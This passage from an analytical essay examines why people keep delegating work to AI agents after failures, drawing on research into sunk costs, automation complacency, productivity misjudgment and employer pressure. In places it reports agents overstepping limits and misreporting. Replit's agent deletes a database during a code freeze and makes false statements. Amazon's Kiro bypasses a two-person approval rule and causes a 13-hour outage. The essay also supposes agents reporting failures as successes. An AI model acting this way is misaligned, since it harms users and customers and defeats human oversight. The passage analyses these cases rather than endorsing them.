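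Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, ran two experiments, with 36 and 89 participants, on decisions about whether to continue a project. People solved mental arithmetic problems to advance "projects" that had a stated chance of paying out. After solving one problem, they sometimes learned that the project needed another and chose again whether to go on. The researchers compared these choices with choices about projects that needed just one problem, so the remaining work was similar. Their estimates for the larger experiment imply that a typical participant agreed to solve a problem about 62% of the time when they had not yet worked on the project, and about 93% of the time after solving one.

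That is a very large difference, and some of it probably comes from selection. Participants saw the second problem only if they had agreed to the first, so the second-stage choices leave out moments when a participant was tired or bored. People who had put effort into a hard first problem were also more willing to accept a hard second one, but someone willing to do one hard problem may simply be willing to do another. Bogdanov and colleagues also say they could not fully separate effort from time.

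Hours spent prompting an agent are a sunk cost, at least when they taught the user nothing. Custom instructions are partly an asset, because they save work for as long as the user keeps the agent, and a rival agent can often follow them too. A user who stays because the instructions took a weekend to write is honouring a sunk cost, while one who stays because rewriting them would take another weekend is following the forward-looking rule. An observer who sees only that a user stayed can't tell which reason applies.

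### Who is watching

Researchers have often explained the sunk cost effect by a dislike of waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* replicated two of the three scenarios it repeated from a 1996 paper by Arkes. In one of those two, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason. But people also persist when stopping would waste nothing, a condition that *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* tested in two experiments. Participants persisted more after either they or a partner had invested effort. They also persisted more when they believed the partner could see their decision, although the researchers had not predicted this.

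Mattei (2026) draws a broader argument from three such "waste-free" studies in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Milan. Mattei argues that people persist to protect their reputation and relationships, and that escalation fades once the audience and the obligations are gone. In another part of the dissertation, voters rewarded decision-makers who stayed committed. If Mattei is right, persisting can be a smart choice for the person who does it even when the project is a loss for everyone else.

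This would make recommending an agent to colleagues a stronger reason to keep using it than having paid for it. A developer who persuaded a team to adopt an agent has an audience, and may also feel obliged to the team for the effort it spent learning the agent. A hobbyist who spent the same amount alone has neither reason to continue. However, older work by Sleesman and colleagues found little connection between escalation and whether other people would evaluate the decision, though Mattei might answer that an imagined audience is a poor substitute for a real partner. Lemkin also admitted that his original app had failed, despite having a large real audience.

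### Why usage data cannot settle it

The customers who have spent the most on an agent are probably the least likely to cancel after a serious error. A vendor could easily check this, but every explanation of why users stay predicts it. People for whom an agent works well buy more of it and have more to lose by leaving. They also have more experience with it, so one error should change their opinion less, as happened with the more experienced shop owner. An analyst who saw only their spending might wrongly attribute their decision to stay to the sunk cost fallacy.

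Price adds another distortion. If a high fee drives doubtful customers away at the start, as the longer wait did on YouTube, those who pay it will be unusually keen. Comparing them with people who joined during a cheap promotion would make the fee appear to create loyalty. An analyst could adjust for how often each customer uses the agent and for what, but not for how much the work is worth to them or which alternatives they have, because the vendor doesn't know either.

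Refunding a random half of users after a shared failure avoids these problems, because chance determines which users recover their past spending. Participants could pay for the agent's work with money they earned in the study, and researchers could stage a harmless error as the failure. Announcing the refund lottery at the start would keep participants from mistaking a refund for an apology. Everyone should face the same future price and be able to continue, switch, restrict the agent's access, or stop altogether.

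A refund also leaves people with more money, which might make them more willing to pay for something else. So a third group should receive the same amount as an unrelated bonus. If sunk costs keep people with an agent, those given refunds should leave more often than those given bonuses. Some people may think of the bonus as offsetting their fees, which would make the difference smaller. The project should be easy to move to the rival agent, because otherwise the test would measure attachment to unfinished work.

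The study would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations with an ordinary two-sided test. If half the participants would leave anyway, an effect of that size would change the share who leave by four to five percentage points. A company with 200 users of an agent could not reliably detect that difference by refunding half of them. If most of its staff kept using the agent after an error, the company would have little reason to blame sunk costs.

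A refund doesn't give back the time users spent, so effort needs a separate test. Researchers could randomly assign participants a long or short set-up chore that teaches them nothing about the agent and produces nothing useful. To test self-justification, they could ask everyone to rank several agents, then give some people their first choice and others an agent picked at random. Comparing only people who got their favourite would separate the effect of choosing an agent from the effect of preferring it. Half of each group could also be asked to decide, in front of colleagues they had recommended the agent to, whether to keep using it. If people kept the agent when colleagues were watching but dropped it otherwise, a private way to change their minds would do more than a refund to help them stop.

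## The view that users do not take the warnings in

Many users may keep delegating without ever deciding to, because they don't recognize the warning signs. They approve a destructive command without reading it, take an error for a fluke, or believe the agent is saving them hours when it isn't. Explanations based on past investment assume instead that users notice a failure and then find a reason to stay. Most of the evidence that users miss the signs comes from flight simulations, investment exercises and chatbots, and only some from agents.

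### Warnings that people miss

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. In automation bias, a related problem, people let the system's output replace their own search for information, so they overlook problems it fails to flag and follow it when it is wrong. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They report that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

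Parasuraman had demonstrated the problem in 1993 with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. People whose only task was to watch the gauges missed few failures in either case.

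If the same holds for agents, users are least likely to notice a failure when the agent works steadily and they are busy with something else, which are also the conditions that make an agent attractive.

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which is supposed to bring the user's attention back. But people soon pay less attention to repeated warnings. In a 2015 brain-imaging study of computer security warnings, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that visual processing dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and dropped further after that.

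Skipping a prompt can be reasonable. Suppose reading one takes ten seconds, which costs about 17 cents at $60 an hour. If one prompt in a thousand would lead to $4,000 of damage, the expected harm is $4 per prompt, and reading is worthwhile even if it stops only one in twenty of the harmful actions. If the worst outcome is a $50 loss at the same odds, the expected harm is five cents, and the user is right not to read. But the two kinds of prompt may look the same on the screen, so a habit that was sensible in a test copy carries over to the live system.

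Reading the output may not be enough either. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments on "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 1,372 participants answered seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

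In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles and followed about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. They were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not reliably fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

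The 80% figure overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

Another of the experiments comes closer to the situation of a user who persists after a warning sign. Half the participants received a small reward for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

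| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Solved the puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Feedback helped a good deal, but people still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers and did much worse than they did alone. These averages include puzzles people answered before getting any feedback, so they may understate what participants had learned by the end. Shaw and Nave also note that they observed people in a single session, so they can't say how trust changes over months. Their participants used a chatbot, so the closest parallel is a user who reads an agent's plan or report and accepts it.

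### Warnings that could mean two things

A user can notice a failure and still not know what it means. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, argued that participants in escalation studies may never have seen a course of action that had truly failed. The students Staw studied saw a division decline for five years, but companies sometimes recover from worse declines. Bowen thought much apparent escalation was a response to equivocal feedback, meaning results that people can interpret in more than one way.

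To test this, Bowen gave 208 students an investment task in fourteen versions, which varied how clear the feedback was and whether students had a standard for judging it, among other things. Students who saw the situation as clearly negative stopped investing, while those who found it more ambiguous invested more. Having a standard also reduced investment when students thought results had fallen below it. But part of this evidence rests on how students perceived the situation, and people who have already decided to stop may be more likely to call the results clear.

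The psychologists Donald Hantula and Jennifer DeNicolis Bragger tested the theory in *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment* (1999). Participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. At first, some received clear feedback and others equivocal feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Only the participants used to equivocal feedback increased their spending. Again, the effect was weaker when participants had a standard to judge the results by.

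An agent that succeeds nine times in ten gives ambiguous feedback of this kind. If an update lowers its success rate to seven in ten, there is still a 15% chance that it will fail at most once in its next ten tasks, which would seem normal. An agent that hasn't changed has a 26% chance of failing at least twice in ten tasks.

Bayes' rule shows how slowly the evidence builds up. After each task, the user multiplies the odds that the agent has got worse by

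P(result if the agent has got worse) / P(result if it has not)

A failure multiplies the odds that the agent has got worse by 0.3/0.1, or 3. A success multiplies them by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. A user who starts with a 10% chance that the agent has got worse should raise this to 25% after one failure, but three successes after that bring it back down to about 14%. If the agent really has got worse, the user will need roughly 30 tasks on average to be 90% sure.

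Someone whose agent used to fail once in a hundred tasks would notice a decline much faster, because a single failure would multiply the odds of a decline by 30. This is consistent with what Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger found. Users may stay with a mediocre agent through a decline that would make them leave an excellent one.

Carrying on through those 30 tasks is not necessarily a mistake, so Bowen's argument partly supports the view that continuing is often reasonable. It becomes a mistake when the user credits the agent with every success but blames each failure on something else, such as a badly worded prompt. Lila did something like this when she blamed herself for the time she had wasted with ChatGPT. False reports of success have a similar effect. If an agent succeeds seven times in ten and reports two of every three failures as successes, a user who believes the reports will think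 it succeeds nine times in ten.

Some failures are unambiguous, however. When an agent deletes a database during a code freeze, the user may be unsure how often it will happen again, but the agent has clearly done something wrong.

### Benefits that people misjudge

Users can also notice every failure and still reach the wrong conclusion, because they overestimate how much the agent helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found an example of this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

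Sixteen developers submitted 246 tasks from mature software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24% before they started, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At these averages, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 without it, but the developer would have believed it would take about 149.

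This mistake is easy to make because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. The developers knew how long they had spent with AI but had to guess how long they would have needed without it. The decision to keep an agent can depend on such a guess. The shop owner's agent was $60 better than the contractor, assuming supervision would cost $500. If supervision costs 12% more, the advantage disappears.

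METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and lower pay. Ten of the original developers took part along with 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI made the returning developers 18% faster and the new ones 4% faster, but both estimates are consistent with a slowdown of up to 9%.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider the data unreliable. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Some also worked on something unrelated while their agents ran, which made their time hard to measure. Complacency appears under this kind of divided attention. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than it did in early 2025, and that the trial probably missed much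 of the benefit.

The original trial may have had a milder version of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The developer could believe in a slowdown a few months earlier, but found it "much much harder to believe" with newer models.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave all participants the same task instead of letting them choose. They had to speed up a program for training an AI model, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. This comparison shows how much the tools have improved, but not how much faster people work with AI than without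 it.

These later results make it unwise to cite the 19% slowdown as a fact about current agents, but they don't show that users have become better at judging the benefit. Developers who refuse to work without AI may have learned how much it helps them, or they may be making the same mistake as those in the first trial. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other field experiment that had measured people's productivity and also asked them to estimate it (METR, 2026), so the evidence for a gap of about 40 percentage points comes from 16 people.

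There are hints that the gap persists. In the same publication, METR reports a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The difference makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that didn't need one. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

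Some of the extra work agents create also falls on people other than the user. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that agents raised coding productivity. But colleagues took longer to review the code, wrote more comments and asked for revisions more often, so the firms' output rose by less than coding productivity did. A developer who sees the quick first draft but not the slow review will overestimate how useful the agent is.

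### Apologies that change nothing

After a failure, an agent often produces a fluent apology or confession, such as the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked". A person's apology is usually some evidence that they will behave better, because admitting fault is unpleasant and they will remember it. A language model's apology involves no such discomfort, and the next session has no record of it unless the product stores the exchange. That session also uses the same model, with the same access to the user's files.

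Bayes' rule also implies that an apology should restore confidence only if agents that will not repeat the error are more likely to apologise than agents that will. If both kinds apologise whenever a user complains, the apology is not evidence of which kind the user has, and the user's confidence should stay where it was after the failure.

An apology can still be useful if it names a cause that the user can check, such as test and live versions sharing a database. It also stays in the conversation, where it may influence the agent for the rest of that session. Neither of these uses is a reason to trust the agent with the same access in later sessions.

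In 2004 the management scholar Peter Kim and colleagues had participants judge a job applicant accused of misconduct. Apologising restored more trust than denial when the accusation concerned competence, but denial worked better when it concerned integrity. If an agent says "I panicked" after breaking an order, that might therefore help restore users' trust, because it makes disobedience sound like a lapse in competence.

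Apologies and explanations restore less trust as failures repeat, at least with robots. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that kept making mistakes and then apologised, explained itself, promised to do better or denied the mistake. After repeated mistakes, none of these responses fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy, and denial was the least effective. The robot used scripted lines, but an AI agent can tailor its apology to the user's complaint, which may make it more persuasive.

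People may also keep trusting a machine for reasons other than an apology. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, all 26 participants followed a robot during a staged fire alarm, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. To isolate the effect of apologies on agents' users, researchers could have the same agent make a harmless staged error, randomly show people either a plain error message or the same message with an apology, and then ask how much access the agent should have next time.

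### Users who know the danger and carry on

Some users describe the danger accurately and keep delegating anyway. Lemkin warned that agents "cannot be trusted" on the day he gave his reasons for staying with Replit. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that 70% of developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Ignorance of the risks can't explain what these people do, and telling them about the risks again would probably achieve little.

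Missed warnings could plausibly explain why even users who know the risks keep delegating. A user may know that agents sometimes delete files and still not notice that the command now on the screen will delete some. Lemkin had spent days documenting false statements by Replit's agent, yet he believed it when it told him that his data was gone for good.

Misjudging the benefits can also explain why users who understand the risk keep delegating. Teddy's view that a tool was "worth the risk" could be wrong even if he judged the risk correctly, because he could still have misjudged how much the tool helped him. Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for users who expect the agent to repeat a failure, since they have already decided what the failure meant.

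To measure how often people miss what they approve, researchers could show users a list of commands at the end of a working session, including some the agent never ran, and ask which ones they had allowed. They could then reveal the answers and offer everyone the chance to restrict the agent's access. Users who fail to recognise a risky command, but restrict access once they see it, had probably missed the warning. Users who remember approving it and leave the access unchanged keep delegating for some other reason.

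## The view that employers and vendors make stopping hard

What people do after a warning sign may depend less on their psychology than on their circumstances. A developer can notice that an agent has deleted a file, understand why, and want to keep the agent away from the live system, yet have no authority to change its access. An employer may judge people by how much they use the agent, or a vendor may hold the data and hosting they would need in order to leave.

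The people harmed by a failure may have had no say in how much access the agent had. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The customers who lost the service had never used Kiro, so they could not have protected themselves by no longer delegating to it.

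### When stopping costs the employee more than the company

Employees may also have good personal reasons to continue when the company would be better off stopping. Suppose the less experienced shop owner, who put the chance of harm at 5.5%, had a manager running the stock-tracking project. Switching to the contractor would leave the business $120 better off. But if switching raised the manager's chance of losing a $5,000 bonus for using AI by 5 percentage points, it would cost the manager an expected $250. A manager who applied the forward-looking rule only to personal gains and losses would keep the agent.

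*Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) describes the same conflict among managers, who may know more than a project's owners about how it is going and expect to lose reputation by ending it. Some managers also ignore bad news that reaches them. *Escalation of commitment behaviour* (Rice, 2010), a critical history of the research, recounts a 1979 study by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw of "trapped administrators", who stand to lose politically if a programme fails. They were more committed to a failing course if their jobs were insecure, and also if they had already overcome resistance to it. An employee who fought to get an agent approved and now fears redundancy is in a similar position.

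### Usage targets and leaderboards

Several large employers have said they expect staff to use AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published a memo calling AI use a baseline expectation and saying the company would ask about it in performance reviews. Teams that wanted more staff would first have to show why AI could not do the work. A Shopify team that stopped using an agent might therefore struggle to get a person to replace it.

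In 2025, Meta's chief people officer told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year, according to Fortune (2026). An employee then built a leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", that ranked about 85,000 colleagues by how many tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) they used. The Decoder reports that Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that the top user used 281 billion, roughly 400 times the average. Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals.

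Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes developers at Microsoft and Salesforce wasting tokens to meet usage targets. *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that some Amazon employees increased their usage by giving unnecessary work to agents they had created with MeshClaw, an internal product that connects agents to workplace software. Amazon had told staff that their usage totals would not affect performance reviews, but several employees suspected that managers looked at them anyway, according to Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026). One described "so much pressure" to use the tools.

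A token count is a particularly bad target if employees are meant to stop delegating at the right time. An agent that tries six times to fix a fault uses more tokens than one that fixes it on the first try, so its user climbs the leaderboard because the agent is failing. Requiring approval for each action slows the agent down and lowers the user's count.

Executives have also publicly committed their companies to AI, so an engineer at such a company who wants agents to do less has to contradict what its leaders have told investors. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and had become five to ten times as productive. "Keep doing it. No limit," Bosworth told Forbes. Roytburg notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta were together on course to spend about $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

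The leaderboard stories are weak evidence that employers keep people delegating after serious failures. They describe staff inflating their usage with pointless tasks. Staff who do this look like enthusiastic users, but they may be keeping the agent away from work that matters.

### Skills that fade and vendors that hold everything

People can go back to doing the work by hand only if they still know how. Wang and colleagues mention an old finding that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it. Some evidence of this with AI comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, in which Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI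 and in 22.4% of those done without it afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed too.

For coding, the closest evidence is about skills that people never acquire. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers tasks using an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the rest averaged 67%. The assistant answered questions in a chat and did not act by itself, so an agent that did all the work might leave its user knowing even less.

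Losing a skill makes it more expensive to give up an agent, even if the agent never improves. At $60 an hour, a task that once took someone ten hours by hand cost $600. If it takes 14 hours after a year without practice, it costs $840, so the agent's fees and errors can cost $240 more before the person should stop using it. Lemkin had never been a developer, so he could not write the code himself.

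The vendor may also supply the other services a customer's app needs to run. Replit provides the agent, database and hosting together. Its competitor Lovable launched Lovable Cloud in autumn 2025, adding a database, user logins and hosting to its app builder. Customers can take their code elsewhere, but they also have to move the data, reconnect the logins and set up new hosting. A person who chose such a product to avoid this work may not know how to do it.

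Suppose moving an app to a rival agent takes 20 hours of the user's time, worth $1,200. The current agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $4,000 loss, and the rival has half that chance. Switching would save an expected $100 a year and take 12 years to pay for itself, so most users should stay even though the rival is safer. If the possible loss were $40,000, switching would pay for itself in a little over a year.

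Lock-in is a weaker explanation for Lemkin's behaviour in July 2025 than it would be now, because SaaStr did not yet depend on its Replit apps and he had relatively little to move. Bundling also helped him, because Replit controlled both the agent and the database and could restore his records when he rolled the project back. Users who assembled the same parts from three companies might have found it easier to leave but harder to recover their data.

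### How a commitment ages

The reasons for continuing can change as a commitment gets older. Jerry Ross and Barry Staw developed this idea in a 1986 study of Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) then applied it to the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose above $5 billion, and the company abandoned the plant before it began operating.

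In their account, a project begins because of its expected returns. If results disappoint, psychological causes such as self-justification and social ones such as the wish to save face can keep decision-makers committed. Organisational causes become more important later, as jobs, budgets and the company's identity come to depend on the project. Winch (2013) summarises the pattern in *Escalation in major projects*: psychological causes are stronger early on, and social and structural ones gain strength as spending and the loss from cancelling grow.

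Parts of Shoreham's history fit this view. A power station earns nothing until it runs, so early spending without a return did not show that anything was wrong. According to News 12, the company had originally planned to finish in 1977 but that year moved the date to 1980, and by then the cost estimate exceeded $1 billion. The company kept asking regulators to let it charge customers more to fund construction. By the late 1980s it was in financial trouble and might not have survived stopping.

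The order of the causes is less certain than the idea that they accumulate. Rice notes that Shoreham did not entirely fit the sequence, and that Staw replaced it in 1997 with a model that combines the causes without ordering them. Staw had concluded that there was little evidence for fixed phases.

A company's use of an agent could develop in a similar way. It might adopt the agent to save money, then keep it after early failures because a director had praised it at a conference. Two years later, the director may have left, but the company has not replaced the staff who used to do the work, and its other software relies on the agent's output. These dependencies could keep the agent in use even if nobody is defending the original decision. The comparison with a power station is limited, however, because a company can often remove an agent's access to one database in an afternoon and keep using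 it for everything else.

The company that owned the Shoreham nuclear plant abandoned it after an outside party, New York State, threatened to take the company over and then agreed to a deal. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reports that under the deal, announced in May 1988, the company would give up the plant for $1 and pay more than $400 million to decommission it. In return, it was guaranteed 5% rate increases in each of the next three years. For an employee, the equivalent of the rate increases might be a promise that restricting an AI agent will not count against them.

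Another 1997 study that Rice describes suggests that position is only part of the explanation. Staw and colleagues found that banks stopped extending bad loans when the manager who had approved them left, even though the successor worked for the same bank. But the successor had less reputation to lose from writing off someone else's loan, so the change could reflect different incentives as well as an end to self-justification.

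### Companies that do stop

Companies often cancel AI projects, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of this view. S&P Global Market Intelligence, a research firm, surveyed just over 1,000 business and technology professionals in North America and Europe for a report published in 2025. Forty-two percent said their company had abandoned most of its AI initiatives before they reached production, up from 17% a year earlier. The average organisation scrapped 46% of its projects between the first trial and wide adoption. Respondents named cost, data privacy and security risks as the main obstacles.

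Most of these were probably trials that companies ended before anyone depended on them, and the survey covered AI in general. In June 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Of these reasons, only inadequate risk controls have much to do with misconduct.

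Companies evidently do sometimes retreat from AI after committing to it publicly. Several well-known retreats were also about money or quality. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Uber had used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then capped employees' spending on tokens. Amazon and Meta had dropped internal tracking that encouraged waste, and an Amazon executive had told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Meta, however, had told Fortune in April that the employee who ran its leaderboard took it down voluntarily, and the company had a separate official dashboard for engineers. The payments company Klarna had boasted that its customer service chatbot did the work of 700 people. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again.

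There is much less evidence about withdrawal after misconduct. After the Kiro outage, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls rather than the agent, and said it had made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. That was a partial withdrawal, and a sensible one if the diagnosis was right. Winch points out that blaming an outside contractor makes it easier to keep funding a troubled project, and blaming the user could do the same for an agent. But Amazon's explanation led to a restriction that would also limit the harm from a faulty agent.

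In May 2025 SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, published a survey of 353 IT professionals. Eighty percent said their company's agents had taken unintended actions, such as accessing systems or data they should not have. Ninety-eight percent said their company planned to expand its use of agents within a year. SailPoint benefits if companies worry about what agents can access, and some of the unintended actions may have been trivial. Companies could also use more agents while giving each one less access. Still, the figures suggest that unintended actions rarely led companies to give up on agents altogether.

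### Warnings without the power to act

If position matters most, clearer warnings will change little unless the people who receive them can act. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some indirect support, since developers who knew about the risks did not review more closely. When the researchers asked the 203 developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of those who answered wanted agents that were bounded, observable or reversible, so they seemed to care about having control. But the amount of autonomy varied more between developers than between kinds of work, which either different employers' rules or personal taste could explain.

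A company could test whether usage targets discourage people from cutting back on agents by ending the targets in some randomly chosen teams before others. If the targets have this effect, people in the first teams should restrict their agents more often after errors than people still under the targets. A fall in total usage would not be enough evidence, because people might only have stopped inventing pointless tasks.

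Researchers could test the prediction about warnings more directly by staging the same harmless error for four groups of employees. One group would get a clearer warning, the second a button that immediately cut the agent's access without affecting their performance review, the third both, and the fourth neither. Suppose 10% of the fourth group managed to restrict the agent by asking a manager. If the view is right, a clearer warning alone might raise this to 12%, while the warning and the button together might raise it to 40%. If the warning alone raised it to 35%, most people had missed the problem. If hardly anyone used the button even after a clear warning, lack of authority could not explain why they kept delegating.

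## Do users react too little or too much to an agent's errors?

Users overreact to an agent's errors if they drop it while it is still the best option, and underreact if they leave it with access it should no longer have. If continuing to delegate is usually the right decision, neither mistake should be common. If users continue because of past investment or because they miss the warnings, underreaction should be much more common than overreaction. Two well-known experiments on this question, both older than today's agents, support opposite answers.

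### A forecasting model and a fire alarm

Algorithm aversion means giving up an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested for it in five studies with about 2,400 people. In the first, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the right answers, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten students would depend on the model's predictions or their own.

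Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for betting on themselves. Yet people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, even though their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Of those who saw both the model's predictions and a person's, 83% saw the model do better. Even the people who saw it do better chose it less often than those who had never seen its predictions, although in one study that difference could be due to chance.

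In the largest study, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to get about 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right. Those who had watched the model expected about 15, and the true figure was 6. Watching the model therefore made expectations more realistic, though still far too high. People's mistake was in how they compared the model with themselves. Seeing their own larger errors barely reduced their confidence in themselves, and most of those who were equally confident in the model and themselves bet on themselves.

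Users could easily make the same mistake with an agent when the alternative is doing the work themselves. The mistake should matter less when the alternative is a contractor or a rival agent. Dietvorst and colleagues found some sign of this in their participants, who seemed more willing to bet on the model against another person's predictions than against their own.

By contrast, volunteers reacted too little in the fire-alarm experiment described earlier, which Paul Robinette and colleagues published as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). On the way to a conference room, the robot led some of them into the wrong room and circled it twice. When smoke then filled the hallway, all the volunteers still followed the robot to an exit at the back of the building instead of using the marked door they had come in by. But only 13 of them had seen it perform badly. Even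 if one in five people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusers about 5% of the time.

In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had entered. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports the researchers' guess that the robot had become an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under time pressure.

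Members of the same team got the opposite result in an experiment without smoke. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people recruited online to find their way out of a virtual maze under time pressure. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. When the robot performed badly in the first round, self-reported trust fell by 53%, and most people who lost trust declined its help in the second.

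The maze game paused to ask people whether they wanted to use the robot, whereas in the smoky hallway the robot was already pointing the way and nobody asked. This may explain much of the difference in results, although the physical robot and the apparent danger could also have contributed.

The failures in the maze were also deliberately easy to recognise. In pilot tests, the researchers tried four other kinds of failure and dropped them, mostly because people took too long to realise something was wrong. Some participants followed one robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. The 53% drop therefore describes how people react to failures they can recognise.

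Serious failures by AI agents may be harder to notice than minor ones. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways an agent can depart from what they wanted, such as overstepping its authority or misreporting what it did. The failures participants considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. People who had experienced a type of failure thought it easier to notice than did people who had only imagined it, perhaps because those who had missed it did not know it had happened to them.

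### What people would pay for an error-prone tool

A more recent experiment lets us compare people's reactions with a benchmark. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that only drew diagrams from written instructions, so it was not an agent. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. They then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool reproduce each one, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded.

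The bidding method gives participants a reason to bid exactly what using the tool is worth to them. After each bid, the computer draws a random price. Participants who bid at least that much use the tool and pay the drawn price, not their bid. If they bid less than the tool is worth to them, they may miss the chance to use it at a price they would have accepted, and if they bid more, they may have to pay more than it is worth to them.

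A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average winnings, should bid $0.50 times the chance of success. The last two columns below are calculations from the paper's figures. One gives the success rate that would justify the average bid. The other gives the right bid if the tool kept succeeding as often as it had in the demonstration.

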